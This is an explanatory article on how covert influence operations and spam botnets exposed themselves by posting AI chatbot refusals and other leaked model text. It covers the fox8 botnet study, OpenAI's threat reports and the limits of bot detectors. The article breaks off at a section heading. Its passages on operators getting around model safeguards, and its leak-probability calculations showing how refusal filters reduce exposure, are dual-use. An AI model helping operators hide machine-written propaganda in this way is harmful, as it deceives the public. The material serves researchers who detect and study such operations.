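# Influence operations exposed by posting AI chatbot refusals

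## How a chatbot's refusal ends up in a public post

A self-revealing post is a public post containing text that shows a chatbot wrote it. One example is "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot browse Twitter", which a fake account on Twitter (now X) published in 2023. The account belonged to the fox8 botnet, a group of accounts under common control that Yang and Menczer (2023) traced and studied in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. The operator evidently wanted ChatGPT to write a reply to a tweet. ChatGPT could not open the tweet and generated an apology, which the account posted under the fake person's name.

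Some posts like this are commercial. The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and apparently fake product reviews on Amazon have contained the same phrase. Others come from influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses nearly the same definition in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). The operator is the person or team running the fake accounts or websites.

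*The Breakout Scale*, a Brookings paper by Ben Nimmo, sets out six categories that investigators often use to grade how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform, while Categories 2 and 3 involve more platforms or communities. In Category 4, mainstream media amplify the material, and in Category 5, celebrities or political candidates do. Category 6 involves a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

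A language model is an AI system that generates text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. In ChatGPT, the user types a prompt into a chat window and sees the model's answer on the screen. A program can also send prompts to a model and receive its answers through a connection called an API, without a person reading the answers. When the model declines a request, the text it returns is called a refusal message.

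### Why models refuse, and why they sounded alike

After its first round of training, a language model just continues whatever text it receives. Companies then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Yang and Menczer cite the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI's usage policies set out what ChatGPT should refuse, which in 2023 included harmful content, disinformation and tailored financial advice.

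The policies also forbid influence operations, however mild the text. The model can't easily enforce that rule because the prompt is its only evidence. A request for a cheerful comment about a new tram line looks the same whether a real or a fake account will post it. The model therefore mostly refuses prompts whose wording looks harmful, and an operator can still use it to write plenty of other text.

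Which prompts a model will refuse is also hard to predict. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. The model answered the neutral version in full but refused the slightly blunter one in a single sentence. An operator who inserts hundreds of different news items into one template faces the same problem, since any of those items might trigger a refusal.

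OpenAI trained its models to word refusals in a particular way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal answer to a request that the model should flatly refuse as a brief apology and a statement of inability, with no padding. In a simplified version of the paper's grading instructions, such an answer scores 7. It loses a point for each fault, such as a judgmental tone, and an answer containing the forbidden material scores 1. Under this scoring, the model has roughly one good way to refuse. The paper came out after the first wave of ChatGPT refusals, so it is better evidence of the kind of training involved than of the exact rules in early 2023.

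In April 2023, a reporter for Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet* asked ChatGPT for a dark joke and got a reply that included both "as an AI language model" and a line about not generating inappropriate content. The two phrases were already so common that people used them as memes. The basic pattern is not unique to OpenAI. Most refusals in the safety-training data used in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) open with a stock phrase and then give a reason, and simple text matching can find them.

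Newer models have partly dropped the apology and the phrase "as an AI language model" from their refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by their wording. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 have nearly stopped mentioning that they are AIs when they refuse (0–1%), but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still did so in 68% of its refusals. The phrase "as an AI language model" is therefore a good sign of text from ChatGPT in 2023, but an unreliable way to identify chatbot text in general.

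### From prompt to published post

Most of the posts in question are short comments or replies, and making one takes five steps.

1. The operator, or the operator's program, picks a post to answer, such as a news item in a busy Telegram channel.
2. The text of that post goes into a prompt together with a persona and a task. An invented example: "You are a retired bus driver. Reply to the post below in under 30 words and say the tram is a waste of money."
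3. The model returns an answer.
4. Someone copies the answer into a fake account, or a program sends it there.
5. The account publishes it.

The Russian-linked network in OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) had what it needed to generate and publish replies with a chatbot: code for posting on Telegram, which its operators debugged with ChatGPT's help, prompts for replies to particular posts, and at least a dozen accounts. Influence campaigns still use this method. In August 2026, OpenAI described one that generated replies to other people's Substack posts, typically asking readers to follow the campaign's own channel.

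Between steps 3 and 4, the list includes no check by a person or by code that the answer is actually a comment before it is posted.

An API usually returns a refusal as ordinary text, just as it would a usable comment. A program that publishes whatever text comes back will therefore publish nearly every refusal it receives, unless it filters for telltale phrases. In rare cases, the provider's safety filter blocks the request and the program gets an error or an empty reply, which leaves nothing to post. Across the 3,200 requests in their main test, Li and colleagues counted 58 such blocks and 2,461 refusals in the model's own words.

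People who post chatbot output by hand should notice refusals, but often don't. Someone with a quota of comments can copy and paste for hours without reading past the first few words. Teams also use language models partly to post in languages that nobody on the team reads well, and someone who reads little Latvian can easily mistake a refusal in Latvian for the argument they requested.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a chatbot's reply was posted by an automated system or by a person who failed to proofread. An Iranian operation once published an article whose website tags (the keywords under the text) included the model's reply to the request for tags. OpenAI's investigators thought the timing suggested automation, but they left open the possibility of "poor proofreading."

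### Five kinds of leaked text

Refusals are the best-known type of leak, but there are others, and they differ in how much they reveal about the instruction behind them. The examples below all come from one imaginary campaign against a tram line.

In a policy refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't write a post accusing the mayor of bribery without evidence," the model could have produced the text, but its training steered it away. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted thousands of refusals from public training data in *Cannot or Should Not?* and call this group "should not" refusals. When the message includes a reason, it usually restates the request, so the reader learns the target and the accusation. But refusals often give no reason. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, gave none in 92% of its refusals. A leaked "I'm sorry, I can't help with that"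 shows little more than that the operator asked for something the model declined.

Some refusals state an inability, such as "I can't browse the internet, so I'm unable to read the post at that link." Von Recum and colleagues classify these as "cannot" refusals, a group that covers missing tools, skills and information. The request may have been innocent, but the refusal still shows something about the operator's method. Here, the prompt contained a link instead of the text of a post, and the goal was a reply. A similar message, "Please provide the article you would like me to comment on," suggests an empty slot in a template, probably because a program failed to fetch the article, though a person can also forget to paste it.

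The word "can't" in a refusal doesn't show whether the chatbot was unable to do the task or was following a policy, because OpenAI trained its models to phrase policy refusals as statements of inability. Readers have to rely on the stated reason, if there is one.

Some leaks involve no refusal. The model answers the prompt but mentions that it is an AI. It might write: "As an AI I never have to wait for a tram, but I feel for everyone who does!" Yang and Menczer found a real tweet of this type, in which a fox8 account congratulated itself on not having to pay taxes. The instruction was probably something like "write a friendly reply", with no persona or one too thin for the model to maintain. Such a post reveals almost nothing about the operator's aims, and an investigator who searches only for apologies would miss it.

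The framing text that a chatbot wraps around a usable answer is more informative than a refusal. A chatbot might write, "Sure! Here is a 30-word comment from a worried pensioner who opposes the tram," before the comment itself, and a careless operator posts both. The reader then learns the length, persona and position the operator asked for. Vice found a real case on Amazon, a waist trimmer review that opened with the model agreeing to write a positive review of the product, which it named. Operators can't avoid this leak by keeping their prompts inoffensive, because it comes with a successful answer.

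The last kind is a leftover prompt, such as "Reply as a retired bus driver, max 200 characters, do not mention the council." This text comes from the operator rather than the model, and it is posted when a person selects too much text or a program publishes the wrong field. It shows the operator's instructions directly, including what to keep out of the comment, which no reader could recover from a finished post.

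Real leaks can belong to more than one of these groups. Von Recum and colleagues had the same problem when classifying refusals, so they let their categories overlap. For example, a text-only model has two reasons to refuse a request for a graphic image: the content is inappropriate, and the model can't produce images.

### How likely a leak is

Even if a chatbot rarely refuses, an operator who publishes enough of its answers will probably publish a refusal. As an illustration, suppose that the model refuses 0.5% of the operator's requests, that software publishes every answer, and that one refusal makes the next neither more nor less likely.

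The chance that a single post is clean is then 0.995. The chance that 1,000 posts in a row are all clean is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. So the chance of at least one published refusal is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%,

and the average number is five.

A filter that catches 90% of refusals would cut the share of posts that leak from 0.5% to 0.05%. The chance of at least one leak in 1,000 posts would then be 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. That is a big improvement, but still a high risk for someone who needs to stay hidden. With the same filter, the chance goes back up to 99% at 10,000 posts. To get the risk for 1,000 posts down to about 5%, the filter would have to catch 99% of refusals.

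The 0.5% is made up but plausible. Yang and Menczer's counts imply that very roughly 1% of the posts the fox8 accounts wrote themselves were self-revealing, though a few of those posts were not refusals.

The assumption that refusals are independent is the weaker one. They probably cluster, because a model that refuses a prompt once will tend to refuse it again, and an operator may send nearly the same prompt for a whole set of accounts. Suppose the 1,000 requests go out in 100 batches of ten, and the model either answers a whole batch or refuses all of it, again with a 0.5% chance of refusal. The average is still five published refusals, but the chance of at least one, with no filter, drops to 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The operator is therefore more likely to publish no refusals at all, but if a batch is refused, ten accounts post much the same apology at about the same time.

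## Searching Twitter for "as an AI language model" in 2023

In early April 2023, a researcher who posts as Conspirador Norteño (@conspirator0) reported a spam network on Twitter. The accounts he flagged had few followers, few tweets and a recent post containing the sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content." He said the network included at least 59,645 accounts, most of them created between 2010 and 2016. Some had tweeted about unrelated subjects and then gone silent for years, which suggested to him that a spammer had bought or hijacked them. Vice found similar accounts that tweeted about cryptocurrency and Southeast Asian politics between refusals. Vice did not identify an operator, so the political tweets may have been part of a campaign or filler.

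The programmer Simon Willison tried the more general phrase and reported on 17 April, in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"* (Willison, 2023), that it turned up "hundreds of bot accounts" running on OpenAI's models. He thought someone could do excellent disinformation research by looking at what the accounts tweeted about and whom they followed, if Twitter still had an affordable search API.

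The Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024) reports that, besides the Amazon reviews, hundreds of supposed news sites contained the same wording. Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found these sites partly through Google.

### From 12,226 tweets to one botnet

Yang and Menczer, at Indiana University, could still search Twitter's archive. They looked for "as an ai language model" in tweets from 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They credit the users @conspirator0 and @jsrailton with inspiring them to try the phrase.

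The researchers checked 100 of the 9,112 accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers. The other 24 looked like bots using a language model, though the researchers couldn't be certain, because a language model's text reads much like a person's. The sample is small, but it suggests that between 1,500 and 3,000 of the accounts were bots.

Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, so the researchers narrowed their results to accounts that had linked to at least one of them, which left 1,140. The sites looked like ordinary news outlets, and one shared the name Fox 8 with a real one, so the researchers called the botnet fox8. All three domains were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023, with the owner's identity hidden. The sites shared an IP address and apparently a design, listed no editorial staff, and took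 all their articles from established outlets such as Vox and Forbes. Pop-ups urged visitors to install suspicious software.

The accounts' behavior also suggested a common operator. Each fox8 account followed about 13 of the others, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real users vary widely. The chance of a reply between any two fox8 accounts was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase, whose users at least shared an interest in AI. The fox8 accounts also resembled one another in their mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, and many posted selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites.

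The real botnet was probably larger than 1,140 accounts, because the search would have missed any account that promoted the same websites but never posted the phrase. The accounts it found had posted 1,205 self-revealing tweets, barely more than one each, so there may well have been many related accounts with none. The leak rate of roughly 1% that these counts imply is therefore probably too high for the botnet as a whole.

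Fox8 promoted cryptocurrency sites, and the study did not show it to be a political operation. Its most frequent hashtags mostly concerned cryptocurrency or blockchains, as did most of the outside accounts it replied to and retweeted. Menczer, in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* (2026), describes the bots as "involved in crypto scams." He also writes that they gained significant numbers of followers and influence, which is hard to reconcile with the study's figures. The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts, and the study did not measure influence on real users.

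### What the leaked tweets contained

The researchers sorted the 1,205 self-revealing tweets by hand.

| Content of the tweet | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to write harmful, hateful or negative text | 980 | 81.3% |
| Statement of inability, such as being unable to browse Twitter | 148 | 12.3% |
| Refusal of other forbidden content, such as financial advice or political opinions | 49 | 4.1% |
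| Positive message that mentions being an AI | 23 | 2.0% |
| Other | 5 | 0.4% |

Yang and Menczer believe that the operator used a variety of prompts, only some of them hostile. They warn against concluding that four-fifths of the prompts asked for abuse, because malicious prompts are more likely to produce a self-revealing answer.

Refusals can greatly overrepresent harmful prompts. Suppose an operator sends 10,000 prompts, of which 500 ask for something harmful and 9,500 are harmless. If the model refuses 20% of the harmful prompts and 0.2% of the harmless ones, it refuses 100 harmful prompts and 19 harmless ones. Harmful prompts then account for 84% of the refusals but only 5% of the requests. Researchers can't determine from the leaked tweets what mix of prompts the fox8 operator used, because the successful answers look like any other tweet.

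The "harmful" label is based on what the model wrote when it refused, and many of the messages cite OpenAI's rules without describing the request. Models also refuse some harmless prompts by mistake. So 81.3% is the share of leaks that looked like refusals of harmful content, and the share that came from hostile requests could be lower.

The inability messages are more informative about how the botnet worked. The researchers often found them in replies, including some requests for more information. They infer that the operator used ChatGPT to hold conversations with other accounts, and sometimes the bots chatted with each other.

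### Could software have found the bots without the slips?

Yang and Menczer next tested whether existing tools could detect the fox8 accounts. They began with Botometer, a program from Menczer's laboratory that scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 on how bot-like they are, using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections. They counted any score above 2.5 as a detection. Botometer's recall, the share of actual bots it caught, was close to zero. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and the fox8 accounts individually behaved much like people.

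The other two tools were AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. GPTZero needs at least 250 characters, so the researchers joined each account's tweets into one document. GPTZero also gives each sentence a probability of being AI-written, which the researchers checked separately for the tweets that revealed they came from a chatbot. All the probabilities were near zero, even for sentences from those tweets.

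OpenAI's classifier, released in January 2023, did a little better. Its web page required at least 1,000 characters, and when the researchers submitted each account's tweets as one block, it rated most blocks as human. They then submitted single tweets through the undocumented API behind the page. Self-revealing tweets mostly got very high scores, while the scores of the bots' other tweets were spread from 0 to 100.

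Averaging the scores for each account helped distinguish bots from humans. The researchers tested this on the 1,140 fox8 accounts and 1,140 human accounts whose tweets predated ChatGPT by years. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. With a cutoff of 52.7, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84.

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

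A perfect tool has an F1 score of 1, and a high score requires reasonably good precision and recall. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1 on the same test set, so 0.84 somewhat overstates the tool's performance.

The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of the error rates behind that number. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the cutoff catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about 34% of the humans. With equal numbers of bots and humans, precision is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.34), or 74%, and F1 is 0.84.

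The method failed on Twitter at large. The researchers drew 4,000 accounts from a random sample of tweets posted between 8 and 14 May 2023. Of these, 1,986 were still accessible and had at least one recent English tweet that wasn't a retweet. The method labeled 815 of them, or 41%, as bots. The researchers then examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand, looking at their profiles, followers and any signs of coordination. Only a few seemed suspicious, and even for those the researchers couldn't say definitely that a language model had written the posts.

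Short text caused some of the errors. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had only one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60. But a detector with this error rate would have performed poorly anyway, because bots using a language model were rare. Suppose that 1% of the 1,986 accounts, or about 20, were such bots. At the rates estimated above, the method would catch 19 of them and also flag about 670 of the 1,966 humans. Its precision would be about 3%, compared with 74% on the test set, where half of the accounts were bots.

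Searching for a leaked phrase works better because people rarely post it by accident. Some people quote it deliberately, so the researchers still had to check the results by hand and use the links to the three websites to identify a botnet.

In 2023, OpenAI withdrew its classifier for low accuracy, and Twitter, which became X that July, ended free API access for researchers. OpenAI had warned from the start that the tool was "not fully reliable." In the company's own evaluation, it labeled only 26% of AI-written text as likely AI-written and wrongly gave that label to 9% of human text, the technology news site DIGIT reported when OpenAI withdrew the tool. Yang and Menczer had published their test set, but they warned that it might become impossible to repeat the analysis or find new botnets the same way. In 2026, Menczer wrote that researchers no longer had the platform data needed to detect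 such operations.

### Later sightings on X

People kept finding leaks on X without that access. In January 2024, a verified account replied to a tweet about Hunter Biden, the US president's son, with an apology that the requested response would violate OpenAI's policy. The Anchorage Daily News reported that the writer Parker Molloy had posted a video of many verified accounts with almost the same message. Nothing in the report ties these accounts to a political campaign.

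The clearest political case from that year is a network on X that supported Rwandan President Paul Kagame and his party, described in *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024). The network had at least 464 accounts and had produced more than 650,000 messages since January, Wack wrote in The Conversation's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024). The accounts flooded discussion of a journalistic investigation into the death of a government critic, and later promoted Kagame's candidacy in the July election. Some posts included the instructions for generating the propaganda, and such mistakes helped the researchers trace other accounts. *Rwandan election content* (2024), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirms that people in Rwanda had used ChatGPT to write the comments. None of the posts OpenAI's investigators found had reached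 ten replies, likes or shares.

Two of the same researchers, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University, then found a political network in the United States. In *Digital Yard Signs*, they counted at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, all replies to real users. The accounts backed Donald Trump and other Republicans, attacked Democratic senators, and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also posted about sports, probably as camouflage. In May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI" and offered to help.

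In June, the operator switched to a model with fewer restrictions, but the leaks continued. The new model often added notes on how it had followed its instructions, and the accounts posted those too. One was a note that the tweet did not mention Israel, as instructed. Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and skillful to be the work of a lone enthusiast, and that its mix of targets did not look like a foreign government's, so they considered a domestic campaign possible or even likely. By mid-September, the network's posts had received 5,584 likes and reposts in total, about one for every 23 posts.

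Another pro-Trump network was exposed just before the November election. In DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024), the researcher Elise Thomas says she spotted the first accounts by their general style, then confirmed her suspicion by looking for "refusals and confessions." She found several dozen accounts at first and more later. Because refusals were rare, she thought the operator had found a fairly effective way around OpenAI's safeguards. She did not know who ran the network and doubted that it was changing anyone's opinions.

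CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024) describes the largest and least active of the political networks. It had at least 5,000 accounts, most of them dormant, and mainly reworded and amplified divisive posts about US politics. CyberCX, an Australian security company, inferred from malformed outputs and other evidence that the system was still under development, and noticed that its operators were correcting their mistakes over time. It linked the system to China, including to a researcher affiliated with a Chinese university and AI company. The Australian news site Crikey reported in 2026 that some accounts had posted a line that began "As an AI language model" and promised obedience to principles set by the Chinese government. The line is consistent with a Chinese language model, but such a model might well write it for any customer, and CyberCX could not prove that the government ran the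 network.

The slips continued in what seems to be a successor network. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) examined accounts whose supposed owners lived in Australia, the United States and the Philippines, and concluded that the network very likely originated in China. According to Crikey, one account asked its readers for "the news event so I can write a relevant Twitter post."

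Bots that post political text are not always part of a political operation, as an Australian case from August 2024 shows. At least 37 accounts posted strikingly similar messages in support of Linda Reynolds, a former defense minister who was suing a former employee for defamation. People noticed the accounts because of the posts' stilted wording and timing, not because of a chatbot refusal. Some X users speculated that Reynolds had paid for the posts, and news outlets suggested a foreign state was responsible. Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, looked through the accounts' other tweets and found comments for and against both sides of politics in three countries, apparently generated from a news feed. Many of the accounts followed cryptocurrency and marketing influencers. She thought it very possible that the operator planned to sell the accounts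 as fake followers and used the AI-written tweets to make them look real.

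## What OpenAI's threat reports recorded

The researchers who found fox8 and the political networks on X could see only what the accounts posted. OpenAI can see a campaign's prompts and all the answers its models returned, including those that look like ordinary tweets. But it often doesn't know where the text ends up, so its investigators have to search the internet for matching posts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published on 30 May 2024, described five influence operations that the company had cut off in the previous three months. It traced Bad Grammar and Doppelganger to Russia, Spamouflage to China, and the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) to Iran. STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth, which OpenAI nicknamed Zero Zeno. All five used OpenAI's models to write some of their material. As far as OpenAI reported, only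 Bad Grammar and IUVM published the model's own messages by mistake.

### Bad Grammar on Telegram

OpenAI was the first to report publicly on Bad Grammar, a network it linked to individuals from Russia. It chose the name partly because the network kept posting ungrammatical English despite its access to a chatbot. None of the five operations relied on AI alone. They also posted text written by people and memes copied from the internet.

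The network used ChatGPT to debug its posting code and to write replies to Telegram posts, mostly in a few channels. In a sample from February 2024, it tried to generate replies to the three channels it targeted most twice as often as to the next ten combined. One of the three, @SGTNewsNetwork, posed as a conservative American veteran. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already traced that channel to a covert operation from Iran.

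For comments in English, the operators invented Americans from different demographic groups and both sides of politics, and asked the model to write in their voices. Two of these characters sometimes disagreed with each other in replies to the same post. The Russian prompts relied more on themes and less on characters. Typical Russian comments accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West.

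The best-known leak in OpenAI's reports, a Telegram comment transcribed by Quartz, resulted from the use of personas. It began "As an AI language model" and said that the model was there to provide "the desired comment" but could not immerse itself "in the role" of a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein, because of the importance of "authenticity and respect."

That comment revealed the name, age and Jewish identity that the operator wanted to use. It also showed that somebody had requested a comment, but not what the comment was supposed to argue. The refusal was only about the role. The model might well have written the same opinion if the prompt had not included a character, and the operator would then have had an ordinary comment to post.

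OpenAI mentioned "refusal messages" but didn't say how many there were or whether they had led investigators to the network. It could link the Telegram accounts to the ChatGPT users without them, because the accounts had repeatedly posted comments that matched text the users had generated, which is stronger evidence than an isolated refusal.

Very few of the comments received a like or a reply. They usually made up a minority of the replies to any one post, so if the operation aimed to drown out other views, it failed. The operators also generated what look like private messages to another Telegram user, who appears from the texts to have been a cryptocurrency scammer. OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

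### The tags on IUVM's website

Outside researchers have studied IUVM since 2018, and the FBI seized its earlier web domains in 2020. By 2024, its operators were using OpenAI's models to write and proofread articles, headlines and tags for a new site. As described earlier, they accidentally published the model's reply among the tags of one article, which was apparently about Iranian missile exports to Russia. The reply took up the first two tags.

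OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024) reports that investigators suspected software because the operators typically generated an article the day before publishing it, but generated the tags immediately before publication. A publishing program that requests tags as its last step and inserts whatever comes back would produce this pattern, but so would a person who adds the tags last and doesn't reread them.

The text in the tags may not have been a refusal. OpenAI's announcement mentions operators publishing refusal messages on "social media and their websites," which seems to include IUVM. But the case study calls the text only the model's "response message," which could equally be an opening line such as "Here are some tags for your article." OpenAI is also inconsistent about how often this happened. Its general discussion says the tags "sometimes" included messages from the model, while the case study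 records one occasion, which is the safer figure.

IUVM seems to have had very few followers on social media. Its accounts on TikTok and the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki had 360 followers or subscribers in total.

### Mistakes without a refusal

A Doppelganger account on 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, posted a ChatGPT-written comment about Ukraine and the US border as the caption to a video about the war in Gaza. The post appeared in the "Motor Vehicles" channel and received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. OpenAI thinks the operators mixed up their videos. Nothing in the caption showed that a chatbot had written it, so a search for "as an AI language model" would not have found it.

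Some other errors described in the May report have even less to do with language models. Doppelganger restricted its websites to readers in the target countries, but some of its German, Polish and English articles opened only for readers in France. Zero Zeno gave several fake accounts the same computer-generated face, and sometimes two accounts with that face replied to the same post.

The models refused requests from Doppelganger and Zero Zeno, and OpenAI does not report either operation publishing the refusals. Doppelganger had asked for cartoons of European politicians, and Zero Zeno for personal information about people in Israel who had commented on a trade union. A refused image request leaves no picture to post, and Zero Zeno was asking for research rather than a comment.

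OpenAI concluded that AI can change operators' tools but leaves the operators as prone to error as earlier generations were. The mixed-up video and the duplicate faces support this. Posting a refusal, however, is a mistake that an operator writing comments by hand could not make. But OpenAI also found that the models helped these operators write with fewer language errors. Careless operators may therefore be exposing themselves in new ways rather than more often. All of this evidence comes from operations that OpenAI caught, which probably makes operators in general look clumsier than they are.

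None of the five operations had much of an audience. OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category 1 and the other four in Category 2, which covers operations that post on several platforms without reaching authentic communities. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and is now OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the operations still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products did little harm, but follower counts and downvotes are public. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* also notes that Meta had reached a similar conclusion about operations on its own platforms.

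### No further refusals in the reports through October 2025

OpenAI published four more of these reports between October 2024 and October 2025. None of their case studies describes another influence operation posting a refusal.

The five reports contain 21 case studies of influence operations, counting repeat appearances and leaving out scams, spam and hacking. Two of the 21 mention leaked model text, and both are among the five from May 2024. If the two leaks had fallen at random among the 21 cases, the chance of both landing in the first five would be

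5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 5%.

So the drop is probably not just chance, though two cases are very little evidence. Operators may have become more careful, or OpenAI may have stopped mentioning this type of slip once it was no longer newsworthy. The Rwandan case suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

That case appears in OpenAI's October 2024 report, *Influence and cyber operations*. The report's sections on influence and abuse contain eight cases, and OpenAI states how it found each one.

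| Case | Activity | How OpenAI found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian troll" hoax | Fake ChatGPT error message on X | Public reporting | 3 |
| Stop News | Russian-run news sites and comments aimed at Africa and the UK | Meta's threat report | 3, later lowered to 2 |
| A2Z | Comments in many languages, often praising Azerbaijan | Internal investigation | 2 |
| STORM-2035 | Iranian articles and comments, partly about the US election | Public reporting, including Microsoft's | 2 |
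| Bet Bot | Gambling spam on X | Internal investigation | 2 |
| Rwandan election content | Comments on X supporting the ruling party | Research by Clemson University | 2 |
| Corrupt Comment | Attacks on the foundation of the late Russian activist Alexei Navalny | Internal investigation | 1 |
| Tort Report | Complaints apparently meant for reporting Vietnamese independent media to Facebook and YouTube | Internal investigation | 1 |

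OpenAI found four of the eight through its own investigations and four through outside reporting or research. Two of the outside leads involved what looked like leaks. The hoax attracted attention with a fake error message, while the Rwandan network had actually posted its prompts.

OpenAI's description of the Rwandan network doesn't mention those prompts or any other leak. It focuses on other signs, such as accounts that posted hundreds of tweets an hour and identical tweets from many accounts. The investigators also noticed that even the tweets that weren't identical resembled each other, because there are only so many ways to make one point in a short post.

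The way some of the other campaigns worked may have kept refusals out of public view. Corrupt Comment posted replies to Navalny's associates, but OpenAI saw no sign that the operator had asked the model to read the associates' posts. The model therefore had no reason to reply that it couldn't open a tweet, as it had for fox8. A2Z used the model to draft and proofread replies. Tort Report seems to have written complaints for the platforms' reporting forms, where only moderators would have seen a refusal.

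A2Z also shows how OpenAI can stop an operation without waiting for it to expose itself by mistake. The operators used the company's models to write biographies for fake accounts, analyze other people's posts and draft replies. Investigators matched about 150 accounts on X and Facebook to this activity. After OpenAI blocked the operation in early June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting for weeks. Some started again in late August, and a few of their posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI has more difficulty tracking an operator who moves to another company's model, and outsiders would have to find any later mistakes.

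### Slips of other kinds in 2025

The five reports record no leak from the operation with the highest Breakout rating. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described this operation, called Sponsored Discontent, which likely came from China. It used ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles into Spanish ones that criticized the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the day the operator generated the text. OpenAI put the operation in Category 4 because those sites were widely read, though it couldn't measure how many people read the articles. At least one article was labeled "sponsored", so the operator probably paid for some of this reach.

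IUVM appeared again in the same report. One ChatGPT account had written articles both for its website and for a site linked to STORM-2035, which analysts had treated as a separate Iranian operation. The published articles no longer matched the model's text word for word, but OpenAI compared their meaning and concluded that they had very likely been rewritten, possibly to evade detection. Rewriting would also give the operator, or another program, a second chance to remove a stray reply from the model. OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier tags prompted the rewriting.

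A third operation supported one candidate in Ghana's presidential election through a fake youth group. The operation regularly generated comments in sets of 30, and many of the group's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all favorable. The group's website dealt only with Ghana but gave a street address in Australia.

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's June 2025 report, also compares numbers. A Chinese operation posted a TikTok video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. OpenAI's investigators saw the operation generate 220 comments for the video, and TikTok displayed 199 comments under it. The operation therefore probably wrote most of the displayed comments, and the counts suggest this even if no single comment looks suspicious. But only someone who can see what the operator asked the model to write can make this comparison.

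The June report also described mistakes that anyone who looked closely could see. Operators ran a supposed consulting firm in Turkey that they described as a front for gathering intelligence. The menu of its English website included the Chinese characters for "contact us", and OpenAI found no other Chinese text on the site. STORM-2035 also appeared again. One of its accounts, which usually posted in English about Scotland, published a tweet in Spanish about Gaza. OpenAI thought an operator might have used the wrong account.

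Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers and scammers. Its October 2025 report, the second *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), had only two influence cases. One was Stop News, which had begun to make news videos in French. A caption in one video used "ces" where the grammar required "ses," which sounds the same, although ChatGPT had translated the script correctly. OpenAI inferred that a person or program had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

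In the same report, OpenAI lowered Stop News from Category 3 to Category 2. It had given the higher rating largely because the operation's websites seemed to have formed partnerships with organizations such as a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church. Later research by the French government agency VIGINUM and others showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used technical flaws in the organizations' websites to post the partnership announcements without the administrators' knowledge.

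The other case was a Chinese network that posted about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, but part of the network kept posting on X, where the news site Philstar.com found it independently. The accounts were easy to identify because they used stock photos or default usernames and reposted hashtags and videos from earlier operations. People running these operations also still make language errors themselves. In a Russian case from 2026, OpenAI found a supposedly American Telegram channel that promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy."

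## What a posted refusal proves, and what changed afterwards

A refusal message under a political post is good evidence that a language model wrote the text. It is much weaker evidence that software runs the account, that the account belongs to a network, or that a particular state is behind it. Readers often conclude from such a message that they have caught a Russian bot, which assumes all four claims, but any of them can be true without the others.

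### What each claim needs

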